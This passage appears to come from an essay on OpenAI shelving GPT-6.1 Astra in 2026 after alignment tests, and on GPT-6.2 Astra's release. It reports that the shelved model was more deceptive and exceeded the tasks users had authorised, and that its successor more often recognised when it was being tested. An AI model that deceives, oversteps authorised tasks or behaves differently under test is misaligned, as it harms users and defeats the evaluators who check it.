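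OpenAI made the most drastic of these decisions on the basis of ordinary test results. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks that users had authorised. Because the model had to pass before release, OpenAI had to show that it behaved well, and critics did not have to show that its faults could lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI set the tests and the pass mark itself, but it accepted a commercial cost when the model failed.

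OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to its system card, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. A pass is weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognised the test, though a failure is good evidence of a problem either way.
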